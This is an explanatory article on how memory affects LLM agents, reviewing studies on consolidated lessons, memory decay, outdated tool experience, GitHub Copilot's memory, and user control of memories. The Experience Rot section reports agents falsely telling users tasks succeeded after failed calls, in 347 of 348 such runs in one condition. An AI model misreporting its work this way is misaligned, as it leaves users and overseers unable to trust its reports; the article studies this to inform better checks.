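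Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, found a similar advantage for general lessons on programming tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini on each of six coding benchmarks, giving it memories from the other five. On average it solved 52.3% of tasks with no memory, 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows and 56.0% with general insights. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The useful advice was mostly about working methods, such as checking a program's interface before editing it. On a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal, trajectories lowered the score from 31.5% to 27.0%.

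### Grouping records before writing lessons

If bad grouping produces bad lessons, an agent could sort its trajectories before it consolidates them. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts them by the structure of a task instead of its subject. A lunch order and a grocery order could belong together because both involve finding an item, checking the address and paying, even if the agent uses a different app for each.

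When a new trajectory arrives, LifeMem finds similar ones and the groups they belong to. A language model either adds the trajectory to one of these groups or starts a new group. To check whether a group has become too mixed, the system turns each of its n trajectories into a vector x_i of length 1 and calculates

R = |(x₁ + … + x_n) / n|.

R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and about 0.71 for two vectors at right angles. LifeMem splits a group when the group has more than a set number of trajectories and its R is below a threshold. It then writes one general skill for each group. It also keeps the trajectories, so it can write the skill from them instead of from an earlier version of the skill. For a new task, the agent receives similar trajectories from the same environment and the skills of their groups.

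Qiu and colleagues had agents learn from ten environments in sequence, including household simulations, web browsing and data analysis. They compared LifeMem with Synapse, which retrieves trajectories, and with ExpeL and AutoSkill, which extract lessons or skills without first grouping the trajectories. The table shows the average score after the agents learned from all ten environments.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | ExpeL | AutoSkill | LifeMem |
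| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 |

LifeMem had the highest average with each model, beating the next best system by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Learning later tasks also improved its scores on earlier ones by an average of 3% to 7%, whereas Synapse's fell by 1% to 7%. Because LifeMem combines skills with trajectories, these scores don't show how much the grouping contributes. Despite LifeMem's high averages, DeepSeek-V3.2's web browsing score fell from 48.1 with no memory to 34.1 with LifeMem, and the other three systems lowered it by a similar amount.

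### Four kinds of decay

Rewriting is only one way for a memory to deteriorate. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) distinguish four and measure them with a benchmark called AgingBench. The lunch examples here are illustrations.

| Kind of decay | What goes wrong | In the lunch example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | Summarising or rewriting drops a detail | "Under $15, no coriander" becomes "likes cheap lunches" |
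| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | The agent finds a colleague's budget instead of the user's |
| Revision | The agent uses an old value, or can't work out something that depends on several changes | The agent doesn't know what the budget was before the last change |
| Maintenance | A change to the agent itself removes knowledge | A new model takes over the notes and drops the delivery entrance |

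AgingBench generates a long series of sessions in which a program plants facts, changes some of them and adds similar facts as distractions. It asks the agent questions at intervals and checks the answers against its own record, without a language model as a judge. It measures compression, for example, as the share of facts missing from memory at the last check. This measure detects dropped details but not false rules like those Zhang and colleagues found in their agents' notes.

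To locate a fault, the researchers ask the agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory normally. In the second, a perfect search supplies the relevant entries from the agent's own store. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose it answers 50%, 60% and 90% of the questions correctly, respectively. Better retrieval would then add 10 points and better note-writing another 30. The agent would still get the remaining 10% wrong even with the right evidence.

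Zhu and colleagues ran more than 400 tests with ten memory systems and six models, each lasting 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally declined over time, faster with some memory systems than others. Questions that required combining several updates became much harder as changes accumulated, even when the agent had the full history. When the researchers replaced the model that maintained a memory, the new one lost facts that the old one had kept, though stores that relied on retrieval were almost unaffected. A stronger model improved only the stages it carried out itself, so a better model for answering questions can't restore a detail that another model left out of the notes.

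## When experience with a tool goes out of date

A note can also become wrong without being rewritten if the tool it describes changes. El Hattami and colleagues found that after a GitLab update, agents did worse with old memories than with fresh ones, but the study didn't compare old memories with no memory at all. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Experience Rot*. After a tool changed without warning, agents that had used it before usually failed at tasks that agents new to it usually completed.

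### Three agents and a silent change

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client. An agent operated them through tools, each with a definition that gave its name, its purpose and usually the fields the agent could fill in. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail:

| Change | One version | Other version | Visible in the tool definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
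| Field name | attendees | guests | Yes |
| Structure | End time | Duration in minutes | Yes |
| Allowed values | "urgent" to "low" | "p0" to "p3" | Yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Length of event | Minutes | Seconds | No |

Real software has the same inconsistencies. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. Python and JavaScript also number the days of the week differently.

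The changes were silent, meaning the service gave an outdated request the same reply as a correct one. It ignored a field it didn't recognise and interpreted a number by its current meaning. The agent could see what had happened only by reading back the stored event or task with another tool.

Each final task ran in three conditions, which the paper calls arms:

- **No experience:** the agent starts with the final task.
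- **Valid experience:** the agent first completes a similar task on the same version of the service.
- **Out-of-date experience:** the agent first completes a similar task on the other version.

The agent did the earlier task itself, then the final task in the same conversation. The researchers kept only runs in which it succeeded at the earlier task. They tested every change in both directions, from each version to the other, so the results don't depend on one version being harder to use.

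In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event with Frank and Paul and put their addresses in the field "attendees", as the calendar required. The field's name then changed to "guests". When the user asked for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, the agent wrote "attendees" again, although the tool definition it received listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event successfully. In a run without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and invited both people.

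The agent could search the current documentation at any time. Complete documentation listed every field and explained its values. Incomplete documentation gave only a range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4", without explaining whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority. In tests with incomplete documentation, the user's first request supplied the missing meaning, but the final request didn't repeat it.

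### When old experience is worse than none

The table shows results for six models. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the agent searched the documentation before making its first change.

| Documentation | What changed | Success, no experience | Success, valid | Success, out-of-date | Searched, no experience | Searched, out-of-date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | Meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
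| Complete | Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
| Complete | Field or value, listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| Complete | Meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess, and they did well when the service followed the convention they expected. For example, they succeeded in every run when the service measured event lengths in minutes, but in only 17% of runs when it used seconds. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess, but when the experience was out of date, every agent that had it followed the old, now incorrect rule in its first attempt.

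Whether the experience is worth having therefore depends on how likely the tool is to have changed. If that probability is q, an experienced agent does better than a newcomer with incomplete documentation when

(1 − q) × 100% + q × 23% > 63%,

or when q is below about 48%. With complete documentation, the limit falls to about 21% for numbers whose meaning can change. For fields and values it is zero, because newcomers already succeeded every time. Experience could then save the agent some work but couldn't make it more accurate.

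Users would rarely have learned of these failures from the agent. Agents with out-of-date experience reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs when the documentation was complete, and in 92% of failed runs when it was incomplete.

Results varied widely between models. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the result after every change it made, and it succeeded in 93% of runs with out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation. The other five models averaged about 9% under the same conditions, compared with 56% when they had no experience. In the tests where the definition listed the current fields, agents that made the old call recovered in 94 of 97 runs when they read back the result, but in only 1 of 184 when they didn't.

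### Why experienced agents stop checking

Among agents that wrote any reasoning before their first change, 69% of those without experience planned to check the documentation, compared with fewer than 10% of those with experience. About a quarter of the agents with experience referred to the earlier task instead, equally often whether their experience was valid or not. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

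A single successful call was enough for an agent to repeat the old field later, even if it had never read the documentation. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent did not open the documentation, and it still repeated the old field in 61% of the final tasks that followed.

Agents with out-of-date experience did worse the more earlier successes they had. With one earlier task in the conversation, 46% succeeded, compared with 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share that searched the documentation fell from 4% to 0%. Among agents with valid experience, between 97% and 100% succeeded.

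Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call the underlying behaviour experience-following. When a new request closely resembles the request in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the output in that record. This helps if the record is correct, but if it isn't, the agent repeats the mistake, saves the result and may later copy that result. They call this error propagation.

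They tested this with agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent began with a small store of examples, and the researchers varied what it could add. The table gives success rates from the final paper, as reproduced in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, Ida's (2026) slides for a Japanese reading group.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
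| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Every task | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tasks that GPT-4o-mini judges successful | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| Tasks accepted by a judge trained on 300 labelled examples | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Tasks checked against the known answer | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

In all three cases, the agent that saved everything did worse than the one that added nothing, which still had its starting examples and so isn't a no-memory baseline. Agents generally did better when the check on what entered the store was stricter.

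### Deleting records that lead to failure

A strict check at the time of saving can't catch a record that becomes wrong later. Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes a record if, after several retrievals, the average success of the tasks that used it is at or below a threshold. When the researchers checked success against known answers, the rule raised the hospital-records agent's score from 38.7% to 42.1% and the network agent's from 85.4% to 89.6%. The driving agent's score hardly changed. When a language model judged success instead, the rule could make results worse. In the paper's first version (2025), it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

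The rule could in principle remove experience that a tool change has made wrong, but only if the task failures are detected. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the service responded as if the call had worked, and the agent reported success. A judge that relied on either the service's response or the agent's report would keep the old record.

The rule is also slowest to remove the records that used to work best. The hospital-records agent had a threshold of 0.7. If a record led to ten successes before a tool changed and only failures afterwards, its average drops below the threshold at the fifth failure (10/15 ≈ 0.67). A record with twenty earlier successes takes nine failures to drop below it.

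Xiong and colleagues tested their rules on a changing stream of tasks, and performance generally held up well. But they created the change by sorting the same tasks into groups, so the right answer to each task stayed the same.

### Memory files, retrieved notes and skills

In the experiments described so far, the agent's experience was part of the current conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested three kinds of memory that last between sessions, using tasks that the agent could complete only if it remembered something from an earlier task. For example, the user calls two people "my review panel" in the first task and asks for a meeting with the panel in the last.

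The agent wrote a note after the first task. In a new session, it received either the whole note (a memory file) or the three entries that best matched the request (retrieved notes). In another condition, it also wrote a script it could rerun (a skill).

| Where the experience is stored | Success, valid | Success, out-of-date | Cost of out-of-date experience | Searched the documentation, out-of-date |
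| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 points | 2% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 27 points | 24% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 20 points | 34% |
| Skill, with a note | 91% | 61% | 30 points | 27% |

The notes did less damage than the full conversation, perhaps because agents with only a note searched the documentation more often, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Skills did the most damage of the three lasting forms, and 92% of the notes saved with them recorded the old field or value.

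Here out-of-date experience was still much better than none, since agents without it completed only 3% to 10% of the tasks. The old memory held a fact about the user that was still true and a way of calling the tool that no longer worked. With this memory, the agent's first attempt had the right content, such as the names of the right people, in 95% to 100% of runs. An agent that deleted the whole entry after a failure would fix the call but forget who was on the review panel. Storing the fact and the calling method separately would let the agent discard only the method.

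### Which remedies work

The researchers then tried to make agents with out-of-date experience check their work. They added some text next to the user's request and some to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives with every conversation.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
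| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | |
| System prompt: read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | |
| Next to the request: read the documentation first | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | Not tested | |
| Documentation next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | Not tested | |
| Service returns the stored result after each change | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | |
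| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Telling agents that the service had changed made little difference. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation even lowered success. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. They may have seen no need to read the documentation again, although the version they had read was now the wrong one. Placing the same sentence next to the request made every agent search.

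Reading the documentation can't help if it doesn't contain the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent that received the instruction next to the request searched it, but success rose by only two points. The only addition that helped much was reading back the result, because it showed the agent what the service had stored. The agents still made the old call first and then had to find the right value, which some never did. Muse-Glimmer-30B succeeded in only 21% of these runs.

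Tasks took about three model calls when the experience was valid, so reading back and correcting more than doubled the number. But that increase includes the work of repairing a mistake. Xu and colleagues didn't test the instruction to read back and correct on unchanged tools, where a check that finds nothing wrong should add less work. With those tools, the instruction to read the documentation raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the number of input tokens by 40%.

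A service can also return the stored event automatically after every change. This raised success to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the returned event showed the mistake, but the agent didn't try again.

Reading back comes too late for actions that the agent can't undo, such as sending an email or paying for lunch. For these, the agent would have to check the email draft or the lunch order first.

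If somebody knows exactly what changed, software can correct the old records before the agent reads them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents records of successful household tasks in ALFWorld, with the actions written in an older format. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate fell from 72.4% without retrieved records to 20.1% with them. Converting the old actions to the current format changed only 19 of 877 lines and raised the rate to 82.1%, so the rest of the records were still useful. But this method needs a list of old commands and their replacements, which an agent won't have after an unannounced change.

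### Why histories written by researchers hide the problem

Experiments on agent memory often start from a history that the researchers wrote, since this takes fewer resources than having an agent build up its own. To test whether this makes a difference, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's record of its earlier task with one they had written. In the written version, the agent made the correct call for the old service. In one form, it also read back the result before reporting success, as a careful demonstration might.

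| Earlier task | Success with out-of-date experience | Read back after the first change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own | 46% | 30% |
| Written by researchers, with a read-back | 88% | 84% |
| Written by researchers, without a read-back | 58% | 17% |

The agents copied the check along with the outdated call, and the check revealed the error. With this history, out-of-date experience lowered performance by 11 points instead of 54, so a study that used it would have underestimated the drop by about four fifths. The history without a read-back also did less harm than the agent's own history, and the paper doesn't explain why.

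The finding also suggests saving routines that end by checking the outcome, though the researchers didn't test this remedy. If agents repeat whatever procedure is in their history, they could then repeat the check in later tasks. SKILL.nb's built-in checks already work somewhat like this.

### Keeping a record of each change

Another approach is to store the history of a memory as well as its latest state. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoMem, which adds this history to existing memory systems. When an update revises or overwrites an entry, EvoMem saves a "patch" with the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. When a request arrives, the agent receives its current memory and the most relevant patches. This could help an agent that works with two versions of the same software, or one whose user goes back to an old preference.

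The EvoArena benchmark consists of chains of related tasks in which something changes at each step. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page, but the method, folder, permissions and rules change. Other chains cover software projects and users' preferences. Agents averaged 39.6% accuracy across the three areas. EvoMem raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on individual steps and 3.7 points on whole chains.

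The gain on chains was much larger for GPT-5.5 in the command-line tasks. It completed 45.5% of chains with EvoMem and 31.8% without it, while its accuracy on single steps rose only from 62.8% to 65.1%. With EvoMem, it completed roughly twelve more chains but only about ten more steps, so some of the improvement must come from failures being concentrated in fewer chains.

These gains can't all be credited to the record of changes. The command-line agent had no lasting memory before the researchers added EvoMem, so the comparison also includes the benefit of having any memory. Each task also came with up-to-date instructions, whereas the changes in *Experience Rot* were silent. EvoMem saves a patch only after the agent revises an entry. If a calendar ignores "attendees" without returning an error and the agent treats the call as successful, the agent won't revise the entry and EvoMem won't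 save a patch.

### From tools to preferences

The effect in *Experience Rot* is too large and consistent to be chance. The researchers registered most of their predictions about complete documentation in advance, and all of the registered predictions held. It is less certain how often the effect would occur in practice. The services were small and artificial, and each changed in only one detail, whereas a real update may change several things and cause an error that prompts the agent to investigate. The six models didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini, and all ran in the same simple loop of model and tool calls. Agent programs that verify their own work may do better, as Qwen3.8-Flash did.

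*Experience Rot* didn't test changes in what the user wanted, so applying its finding to preferences is an inference. PAHF's questions-only agent provides some support, since it stopped asking once it had notes and then did worse in the household tasks than an agent without memory. But reading back the result of an action doesn't work as a check for preferences, because an order based on an outdated preference still looks correct to the agent. A coding assistant can check a memory against the current code, but an agent needs evidence from the user to detect a change of taste.

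## Memory in a deployed coding assistant

When an agent in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, learns something about a repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history, it saves the fact with the lines of code that support it. Before an agent relies on that fact later, it checks those lines again. GitHub has also measured the effect of this memory on developers doing their own work, while most evidence on agent memory comes from benchmarks.

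### Facts that point to lines of code

GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives the example of a project whose version number, v2.1.4, appears in three files. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review, that updates all three. Copilot's review agent notices the pattern and stores an entry with four parts:

| Part | Content |
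| --- | --- |
| Subject | Keeping the API version the same everywhere |
| Fact | The version must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation |
| Citations | Line 12 of the client file, line 8 of the server file, line 37 of the documentation |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection between client and server or cause subtle bugs |

When an agent starts a new session in that repository, the software adds the most recent memories to the agent's prompt. Suppose the agent has to change the version number in the server code. It sees the entry and reads the three cited lines. If they support the fact, it updates all three files, and its instructions encourage it to save the entry again with a new date. If the lines contradict the fact or no longer exist, the instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

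GitHub considered running a separate service to clean up the store, but decided that it would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to resolve conflicts when they used an entry. Programmers often work on several versions of the code, called branches, so a fact can be true on one branch and false on another. Reading a few lines of code before using a memory shows whether it is true on the current branch, and this added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. Unlike reading back a result, this check can catch an outdated memory before the agent acts.

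The check can confirm what the cited lines contain, but not that they are the only relevant lines. If someone adds a mobile app with its own copy of the version number, the three citations will still be correct, and the agent may miss the fourth file. The 28-day limit can also remove a correct fact that is needed only for a quarterly release.

GitHub tested the check by planting false memories with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries. A false memory with a plausible citation would be a harder test.

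### What changed for developers

GitHub then ran A/B tests comparing users who had the memory feature with users who didn't. Developers accepted (merged) 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. Reactions to the review agent's comments were positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. The first gain is seven percentage points, or a relative increase of about 8%, though GitHub reports it as "7%".

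The post gives no sample sizes, but it reports that both differences have p-values below 0.00001. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if memory had no effect.) That allows a rough estimate of the smallest samples that could have produced them. For two equal groups with rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = 4.42² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

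observations, where 4.42 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to this p-value. The result is about 900 pull requests or 18,000 reactions per group. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the formula treats every observation as independent and a single developer may account for many.

Whether code gets merged is only a proxy for its quality, because a developer can merge code that contains a bug or reject working code that the project no longer needs. The tests compared Copilot with and without its whole memory system, so they also can't show how much the citation check contributed.

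### Benchmarks where memory added little

*VibeMemBench* (2026) measures success by running a project's automated tests instead of asking developers. It has 111 programming tasks from 90 real repositories, all chosen because a lesson from earlier work in the same repository had helped one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same lessons raised success by 1.1 to 4.5 points for four of five other models and didn't change it for the fifth. None of these gains was statistically significant, but all five models took fewer steps.

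Four memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, then built memories from the same history and retrieved one entry for each task. Each system ran with three models, and 11 of the 12 pairings did no better than the same model without memory. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points. Only one of the losses was statistically significant, so the results are stronger evidence that these systems didn't help than that they did harm.

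In 42% of the cases, the model had already solved the task in all four attempts without memory, so an entry could only lower the score. The form of the entries also caused problems. The researchers examined 231 cases in which memory had lowered the score, and in 69% of them the system had found relevant history but dropped the useful fix or buried it in a long transcript. For one bug in aiohttp, a Python networking library, A-MEM supplied 334 lines about a different problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved that task in all four attempts without memory but never with A-MEM's entry. Deleting random lines from such transcripts helped nearly as much as deleting the instructions in them, so much of the harm seems to have come from their length.

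*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found both gains and losses. The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through earlier tasks from a repository while one of five memory systems stored notes. The agent then attempted a new task from the same repository. The table shows results averaged across the five systems.

| Tasks | No memory | Notes from related tasks | Notes from related and unrelated tasks |
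| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 133 that the agent usually failed | 35.3% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| 50 that it usually solved | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |

The best single result on the tasks it usually failed was 42.6%. But most tasks were ones the agent could usually solve, and the 50 in the table are a sample of 211. If they are typical, the average gain with mixed notes over all 344 tasks is only

(133 × 3.5 − 211 × 0.5) / 344 ≈ 1.0 point.

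The researchers also read failed attempts at tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. In 115 of these attempts, a memory had visibly influenced the mistake. The agent tended to reuse an old solution without checking that it suited the new task. Most often it applied the solution to the wrong component, sometimes after already finding the right file.

Giving the agent the full trajectories of its earlier work saved more effort than any memory system did. The agent took about 34% fewer steps than it did with no memory, mostly because it searched and read fewer files, though its prompts were much longer. Its success rate on the tasks it usually failed was at most 39.6%, so the trajectories improved speed more clearly than accuracy.

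### Checking memories against a live database

Memory helped far more in *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026). The Microsoft researchers had an agent answer 40 questions about a company database. The agent had to work out how the tables fitted together and whether a price was in dollars or cents. After question 20, the researchers renamed tables and split columns without telling the agent.

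After each question, a second agent, the curator, received the trajectory and the grade and updated the memory. In one version, the curator could also query the live database to check an entry before saving it. All versions ran on GPT-5.4.

| Version | Correct answers | Queries per question | Cost of answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 39% ± 4 | 8.8 | $3.38 |
| All earlier trajectories | 61% ± 11 | 3.0 | $2.01 |
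| Curated memory | 70% ± 16 | 5.6 | $1.99 |
| Curated memory with live checks | 73% ± 5 | 4.7 | $1.68 |

According to the abstract, live checks raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 73%, but curated memory without live checks already reached 70%. The three-point difference is well within the uncertainty. The reported costs also exclude the curator's work.

Most of the benefit from live checks appeared before the database changed, so they didn't help mainly by catching outdated entries either. A wrong answer scored 0 and a correct one scored 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries. Over the first 20 questions, before the change, the average score was 0.541 with live checks and 0.486 without. Over all 40, the averages were 0.565 and 0.500, which implies about 0.59 and 0.51 for the last 20. The benefit therefore grew only from about 0.055 to 0.075.

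The live checks did improve some entries. Without them, one entry included the correct average and a warning against the calculation that had produced the wrong one, but not how to calculate it correctly. With them, a comparable entry included which tables to join and which rows to include. Another unchecked entry still referred to a table that no longer existed, while the checked version had the new name.

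Copilot checks an entry when an agent is about to use it, whereas this curator checks it when saving it. Checking in advance spares the next agent the work, but the entry can go out of date before anyone uses it. In this experiment, the agent would still have had the old entries when it got the first question after the database changed. The researchers built their agent with Copilot's development kit but didn't test the memory that Copilot's users have. Their curator also learned whether each answer was correct, which an assistant in ordinary use often doesn't.

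### Why the results differ

Memory could help more where agents often failed and repeatedly lacked the same knowledge. All 40 database questions depended on the same hidden structure, so an agent without memory had to rediscover it each time. Two bugs in one repository, by contrast, may have little in common, and an agent can usually find what it needs by reading the code.

GitHub also used a different measure from the two coding benchmarks, the share of pull requests that were merged. A reviewer might reject code that passes every test but breaks a team's conventions, such as how it names log files. Remembering conventions could therefore raise the share of merged pull requests without raising a benchmark score. GitHub's data can't confirm this explanation, because the post doesn't report why developers rejected pull requests.

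Copilot's entries may also be easier to use than the records in *VibeMemBench*, since each states one fact and cites the lines of code that support it. The citation check could prevent some of the errors that Chen and colleagues found, but a fact can be true of the code and still not apply to the task.

Small tests can also disagree by chance. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) ran 48 coding tasks twice with the same small model and no memory, and 9 tasks changed outcome. A test of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points, so it would usually miss a gain of seven points. When Renor reminded the model of its latest finding within a task, it solved 29 of the 48 tasks, compared with 25 without the reminder. On 50 further tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without it, which brought the totals to 47 and 48 out of 98.

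### Preferences that no file can confirm

At the time of GitHub's A/B tests, Copilot remembered only facts about repositories. In March 2026 GitHub turned memory on by default for its individual Pro and Pro+ plans. In May, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026), Copilot also began to store personal preferences, such as how a user likes commit messages (the short descriptions attached to saved changes). The user can state a preference or Copilot can infer it. In June GitHub extended this to company plans, where administrators can export or delete employees' stored preferences, according to its *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026).

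GitHub's documentation describes different rules for the two kinds of memory:

| | Repository fact | Personal preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | The version must match in three files | Likes short commit messages |
| Supporting evidence | Lines of code | May include quotes from the user |
| Check before use | Agent compares the fact with the cited lines | Agent uses its "best judgment" |
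| Where it applies | One repository, for everyone with access to its memory | All repositories, for one user |
| Used in code review | Yes | No |
| Deleted if unused | After 28 days | After 28 days |

A quote can prove that a user once asked for short commit messages, but not that they still want them. If the user's preference changes and they don't mention it, the agent may judge the old one still valid and use it. Using it can reset the 28-day timer, so a stale preference could last as long as the agent keeps applying it. Copilot could also delete a preference that is still correct but rarely relevant. GitHub's A/B results don't cover these cases because they came before the feature.

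Users can correct some of these errors themselves. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) explains that, since May, the prompt asking permission to save a memory has shown whether it will be a private preference or a fact visible to all contributors. But asking the agent to forget a memory only marks it down, according to the documentation for VS Code, a code editor in which many people use Copilot. To delete the memory permanently, the user has to open the settings on GitHub.

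### What developers want to see and control

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly use coding agents and found that 11 rarely inspected individual memories. Most checked them only when something went wrong. One participant opened an agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of old tasks.

All 12 nevertheless wanted to edit the memory in use, approve new entries, and see which entries the agent was following and whether they had affected the result. The researchers built MemoSync to provide this. Before each turn, it proposes changes to the store and lists the entries it plans to give the agent. The agent cites entries as it works, and the developer can stop the agent and correct an entry. Afterwards, a separate model call checks whether the agent followed each entry.

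In a study with 132 participants, people using MemoSync earned 59.8% of the available points on programming tasks, compared with 51.1% for people who shared a notes file with the agent and 47.7% for people with fully automatic memory. The study had no group without memory. MemoSync was already ahead in the first session, when there was no earlier session to remember, so some of its advantage may come from making people think about their requirements.

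Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Three mainly inspected what the agent was going to use or had done, five mainly edited memory entries or chose which ones to apply, and one did both. One developer wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that MemoSync had flagged an entry the agent hadn't followed. Another saw the agent cite an incorrect memory and immediately stopped it.

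Six of the nine participants let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week, and some said they had become more willing to delegate. The trial had no comparison group, and participants used the models for free, so it can't show that MemoSync caused the change or that people would keep using it.

Everyone in the interviews had wanted to confirm new memories, but during the trial week several people found this a burden and wanted fewer confirmations. One thought that a preference for a naming style, once stated, should go straight into memory. Others didn't want to approve the list of entries for simple instructions. They still wanted the agent to ask when it needed their judgment or more information.

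## Comparing the same agent with and without its past

GitHub's A/B tests of Copilot's memory couldn't show which kinds of stored experience helped. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds separately, running each agent on the same tasks with and without access to what it had stored earlier. All seven models did better with stored experience, but it helped much more with facts and corrections than with procedures.

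### Task families and controls

PAST-Bench has 204 short tasks, called episodes, divided into 26 families. The episodes in a family run in a fixed order and depend on the same piece of experience. Each family tests one of four capabilities:

| Capability | Families | Episodes | What the agent has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 5 | 41 | Apply a fact, preference or exception it learned earlier | Outside observers must not receive the source note of a meeting |
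| Procedures | 8 | 64 | Repeat a technical routine in the right order | Group related support tickets, check them, tag them and set their priority |
| Information gathering | 6 | 48 | Look up something already in memory before acting | Find an earlier on-call handover |
| Updates | 7 | 51 | Use a corrected value and ignore the old one | A release freeze has moved from 14 to 16 June |

The agent first attempts a "cold" episode, before it could have learned anything. Learning episodes then reveal the fact or routine, and in the update families a later episode corrects it. The evaluation episodes that follow contain requests that depend on this experience without repeating it. In the information-gathering families, the researchers instead put the necessary item in memory beforehand and also supply a generic default that leads to a plausible but wrong answer.

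Every episode starts a new session with none of the earlier dialogue, so the agent can carry information forward only through its own notes, saved routines, files or searchable history.

An agent might still succeed for reasons unrelated to memory, or fail because it used the wrong entry. Each family therefore includes control episodes, of four kinds:

- **No retention:** the researchers remove the earlier information, so an agent that still succeeds must have found the answer in the prompt or guessed it.
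- **Distractor:** they add irrelevant or superficially similar information.
- **Stale:** they expose the agent to obsolete memories.
- **Wrong mechanism:** they offer an incorrect routine or the wrong source of evidence.

Xue and colleagues count a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than the controls could explain. Their results tables omit the control scores, so readers can't check whether the reported gains meet this standard.

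### How to calculate the gap

Each evaluation episode runs once with stored state switched on and once with it switched off. The model, prompt, tools and grading stay the same. An episode's score is

s = σ × (0.8c + 0.2r),

where c is how much of the task the agent completed and r is how well it recovered from failed tool calls, both from 0 to 1. The factor σ is 0 if the agent violated a safety rule and 1 otherwise. The gap for a family is the difference between its average evaluation scores in the two conditions:

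Δ = S_on − S_off.

In one update family, a rule changes only within a certain scope. The agent program Hermes, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, scored 0.701 with stored state and 0.347 without it, so

Δ = 0.701 − 0.347 = +0.354.

An agent that completes nothing but makes no tool errors still scores 0.2, so these scores aren't success rates. If there were no tool errors or safety violations in this family, the average share of the task completed rose from about 18%, which is (0.347 − 0.2) / 0.8, to about 63%.

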